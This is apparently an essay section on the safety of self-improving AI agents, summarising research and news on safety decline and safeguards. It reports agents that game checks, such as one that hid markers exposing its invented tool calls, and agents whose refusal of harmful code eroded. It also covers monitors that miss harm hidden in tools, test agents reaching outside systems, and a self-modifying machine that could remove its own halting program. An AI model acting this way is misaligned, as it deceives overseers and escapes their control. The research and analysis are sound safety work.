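One of the agents, which used the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. With these strategies, it refused 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 percent before. The share of requests that succeeded rose by less, from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, because the agent often neither refused nor produced the requested code.

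In another experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for short programming problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at a task and had a model select one, but the model sometimes chose a more detailed and more harmful attempt. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only simulated doing so. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent chooses among its attempts in a similar way, though Shao and colleagues did not test it.

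Safety can also decline suddenly. A simulated customer service agent's rate of unsafe answers was steady until round 60 of its conversations, then jumped. Shortly before the jump, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A safety test at round 50 would not have predicted the change.

Some of the paper's other results provide less evidence about self-improvement. Agents created and reused tools in unsafe ways in 65.5 percent of cases on average, but the experiment had no comparison group without self-made tools. Agents also accepted most of the outside software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. When the researchers told one model, Qwen3-235B, to assess safety first, its refusal rate rose from 7 to 69 percent, so much of the problem was that it had not been asked to check.

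Instructions were less effective against stored strategies. Telling the coding agent to treat the strategies as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison by pairing each self-modifying agent with a copy that could not modify itself. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. They first worked on tasks that encouraged speed, completeness or consistency, and could change their instructions, memory or tools in response. The researchers then switched off self-modification and gave both versions new tasks, each with a safe solution. One agent had built a tool that removed private details only on request, although the safe default was to remove them every time.

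The self-modifying agents completed 47.2 percent of the new tasks, and their copies completed 35.7 percent. But the self-modifying agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies never did. This contrast is misleading on its own because the researchers had searched for tasks that the copy handled safely and the self-modifying agent did not.

Counting every task tried during the search gives a fairer comparison. The self-modifying agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the copies in 833 (24 percent). On 242 tasks, only the copy failed. Even this count probably exaggerates the harm from self-modification, because the search kept revising tasks to make the self-modifying agent fail.

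### How a known failure can stay in use

A failure can persist after it is found. Yunbei Zhang, Janet Wang and colleagues studied what happens after that point, using small programs that decide whether an action is authorised. Language models repeatedly edited these programs to make them cheaper to run or easier to maintain. Every program was correct at first, and a separate record of its actions showed whether it had done anything unauthorised. Each program also had to complete the permitted work, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

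After four generations with full testing, the researchers introduced a new condition, such as delegated permission. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 proved unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail by leaving permitted work undone. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did the initial program, which checked permission every time.

Further editing soon produced correct replacements for the unsafe programs. The rules for choosing which program to run and which to edit next determined whether a replacement was used.

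| Situation | Rule under which failures persisted | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 48 searches after the new condition | Rank programs by their old scores: 22 unsafe | Update the scores with the new tests: 0 unsafe |
| 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed replacements failed | Keep the current program: 14 unsafe | Return to the initial program: 0 unsafe |
| 42 failed programs after six generations of repair | Edit the current program: 14 unsafe | Edit the initial program: 1 unsafe |

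The 48 searches used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. In all 22 searches that ended with an unsafe program, the archive already contained a correct one. The unsafe program still ranked first because its score predated the new condition. This could not happen in the Darwin Gödel Machine's original experiments, where the benchmark never changed, but it could in a service whose rules change. The Red Queen Gödel Machine avoids a similar problem by erasing old scores when it replaces an evaluator.

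Updating the scores can still let unsafe programs through if the tests miss some cases. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues tried combinations of events that the original tests did not include and found that 3 of the 48 programs chosen with updated scores were unsafe.

Keeping the current program whenever no candidate passes the tests can also leave a failure in place. This rule is sensible if the current program works, but if it has failed too, unsafe code keeps running until an editor happens to produce a correct version. The system could instead pause or return to an earlier program. It has to test the earlier program again first, because some programs that had passed the old tests failed the new ones.

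The benefit of editing the initial program varied with the language model. The difference was largest with Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired all its failed programs whichever version it edited. A system can edit the initial program without running it, so it can keep a safe program in use while it looks for a better one.

### When safety survived

The same study, which followed 288 sets of matched runs for 12 generations, provides the best evidence that self-improvement can preserve safety. Systems that fully tested every candidate from the start ended with entirely correct programs, as did systems that could return to an earlier program that still passed. Both kinds of system reduced the average computation needed to run their programs by more than 43 percent, not counting the computation used for testing.

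The conditions were favourable because the programs were small, a correct one existed from the start, and people had specified exactly which actions were authorised. The improvement process in Shao and colleagues' coding experiments had no comparable test of whether the agent still refused harmful requests. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes the general point that better performance does not by itself show that safety is intact.

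Adding safety to the acceptance rule is therefore an obvious remedy. *SAHOO* (2026) builds penalties for violated constraints into the improvement process. However, an agent may learn to pass the safety check without being safe. In the hallucination experiment, one agent removed the markers that would have exposed its invented tool calls. Sakana AI also reports seeing changes that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment.

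Monitoring can catch some failures that the tests miss. In Das and colleagues' experiment, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning prevented 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 harmless ones. It stopped about 90 percent of the failures due to changed instructions or memory, but only 55 percent of those due to changed tools. A harmful step inside a tool's code may not appear in the agent's reasoning.

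### The Darwin Gödel Machine's safeguards

Jenny Zhang and colleagues used safeguards separate from the benchmark. They ran all agents in isolated environments with limited network access and gave each run a strict time limit. The agents could modify only their own Python code, with the narrow aim of doing better on programming benchmarks. The archive recorded every change so people could review it and return to an earlier version. The researchers also monitored the runs and did not use the resulting agents in real software projects. They reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

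These safeguards limit the damage a bad change can do, but they do not show that a change is good. For example, an agent with a hidden security flaw can finish within its time limit and leave a complete record. Isolation is also assumed to work, but it can fail. In 2026, agents under test at several laboratories reached outside systems, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

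Jenny Zhang and colleagues also considered giving agents written principles to follow. Getting a self-modifying system to keep them would be difficult. One option they suggested exploring was an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search procedure is also unmodifiable, but it selects agents by benchmark score and does not stop them for unsafe behaviour.

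*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) describes a more detailed version of this idea. The agent could not write to the evaluator, permissions, spending limits, activity log or shutdown mechanism. The system would block an action if a permission had expired or the evaluator was uncertain. Yang presents a design and has not reported an implementation.

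A Gödel machine has no software that is exempt from self-modification. If its designers added a program that could halt it, the machine could remove that program after proving that the removal would raise its utility.

A fixed safety component, like the fixed provers in Hutter's systems, cannot improve itself. If it had still checked the permission shortcut against the old rules after the service changed, it would have approved an unsafe program. People would have to keep its tests up to date while preventing the agent from changing them.

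### Protection in theory and in use

One can argue that the move to testing did not reduce safety, because the proof requirement never protected a working system. The Darwin Gödel Machine at least keeps an archive of earlier versions that can be inspected and restored, whereas a Gödel machine may have no earlier version left.

The argument against this view is that inspection and rollback come after the change has run. Rollback restores the code but doesn't undo its effects elsewhere. If an assistant has sent a patient's records to an employer, restoring an earlier version won't retrieve them. Rollback also depends on someone noticing the failure. In one of Yunbei Zhang's experiments, every program edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct at the end, even though some had performed unauthorised actions along the way.

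How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. Most mistakes by a coding agent that works on benchmark tasks in isolation are reversible, and waiting for proofs would have prevented nearly all of its improvements. A rule that blocks unproven changes would be more useful for an agent that handles private records or moves money, because it would prevent harm that rollback cannot undo. No one can yet apply that rule to an agent built around a language model, so designers have to restrict the agent's powers or find other evidence of safety before it acts.

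### Safety cases for training runs

One way to organise such evidence is a safety case, a method from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines that apply this approach to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. They cover training, containment and monitoring, and recommend, for example, that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating and that a monitoring system be able to pause a run automatically. As The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power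 would be hard.

The proposal was therefore a goal, not yet a strict condition for further training. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models two days later, after a pause, with additional safeguards and no internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced and stated that a model must pass a safety review before advancing to the next stage of development. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered the September plan far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but did not know whether it would be enough.

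A safety case for a training run is like a target theorem in that people can demand it before the run starts, and both depend on their premises. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but reviewers have to judge whether the evidence in a safety case supports its conclusion, and they may disagree. A safety case covers a whole training run, while a Gödel machine needs a new proof for each rewrite. A safety case also addresses danger to people directly, which a target theorem need not do.

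The claims that Apollo Research, an outside assessor, agreed to examine at OpenAI in November illustrate the difference. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists them:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
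- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Assessors can search training data, test results and records of use for evidence against each claim. Even if they find none, the model might behave differently in a situation the tests did not include. A safety case has to include reasons to think this is unlikely, such as the variety of the tests or a monitor's record of catching known failures. A proof could rule it out, but only if its axioms correctly described how the model behaves in every situation it might encounter.
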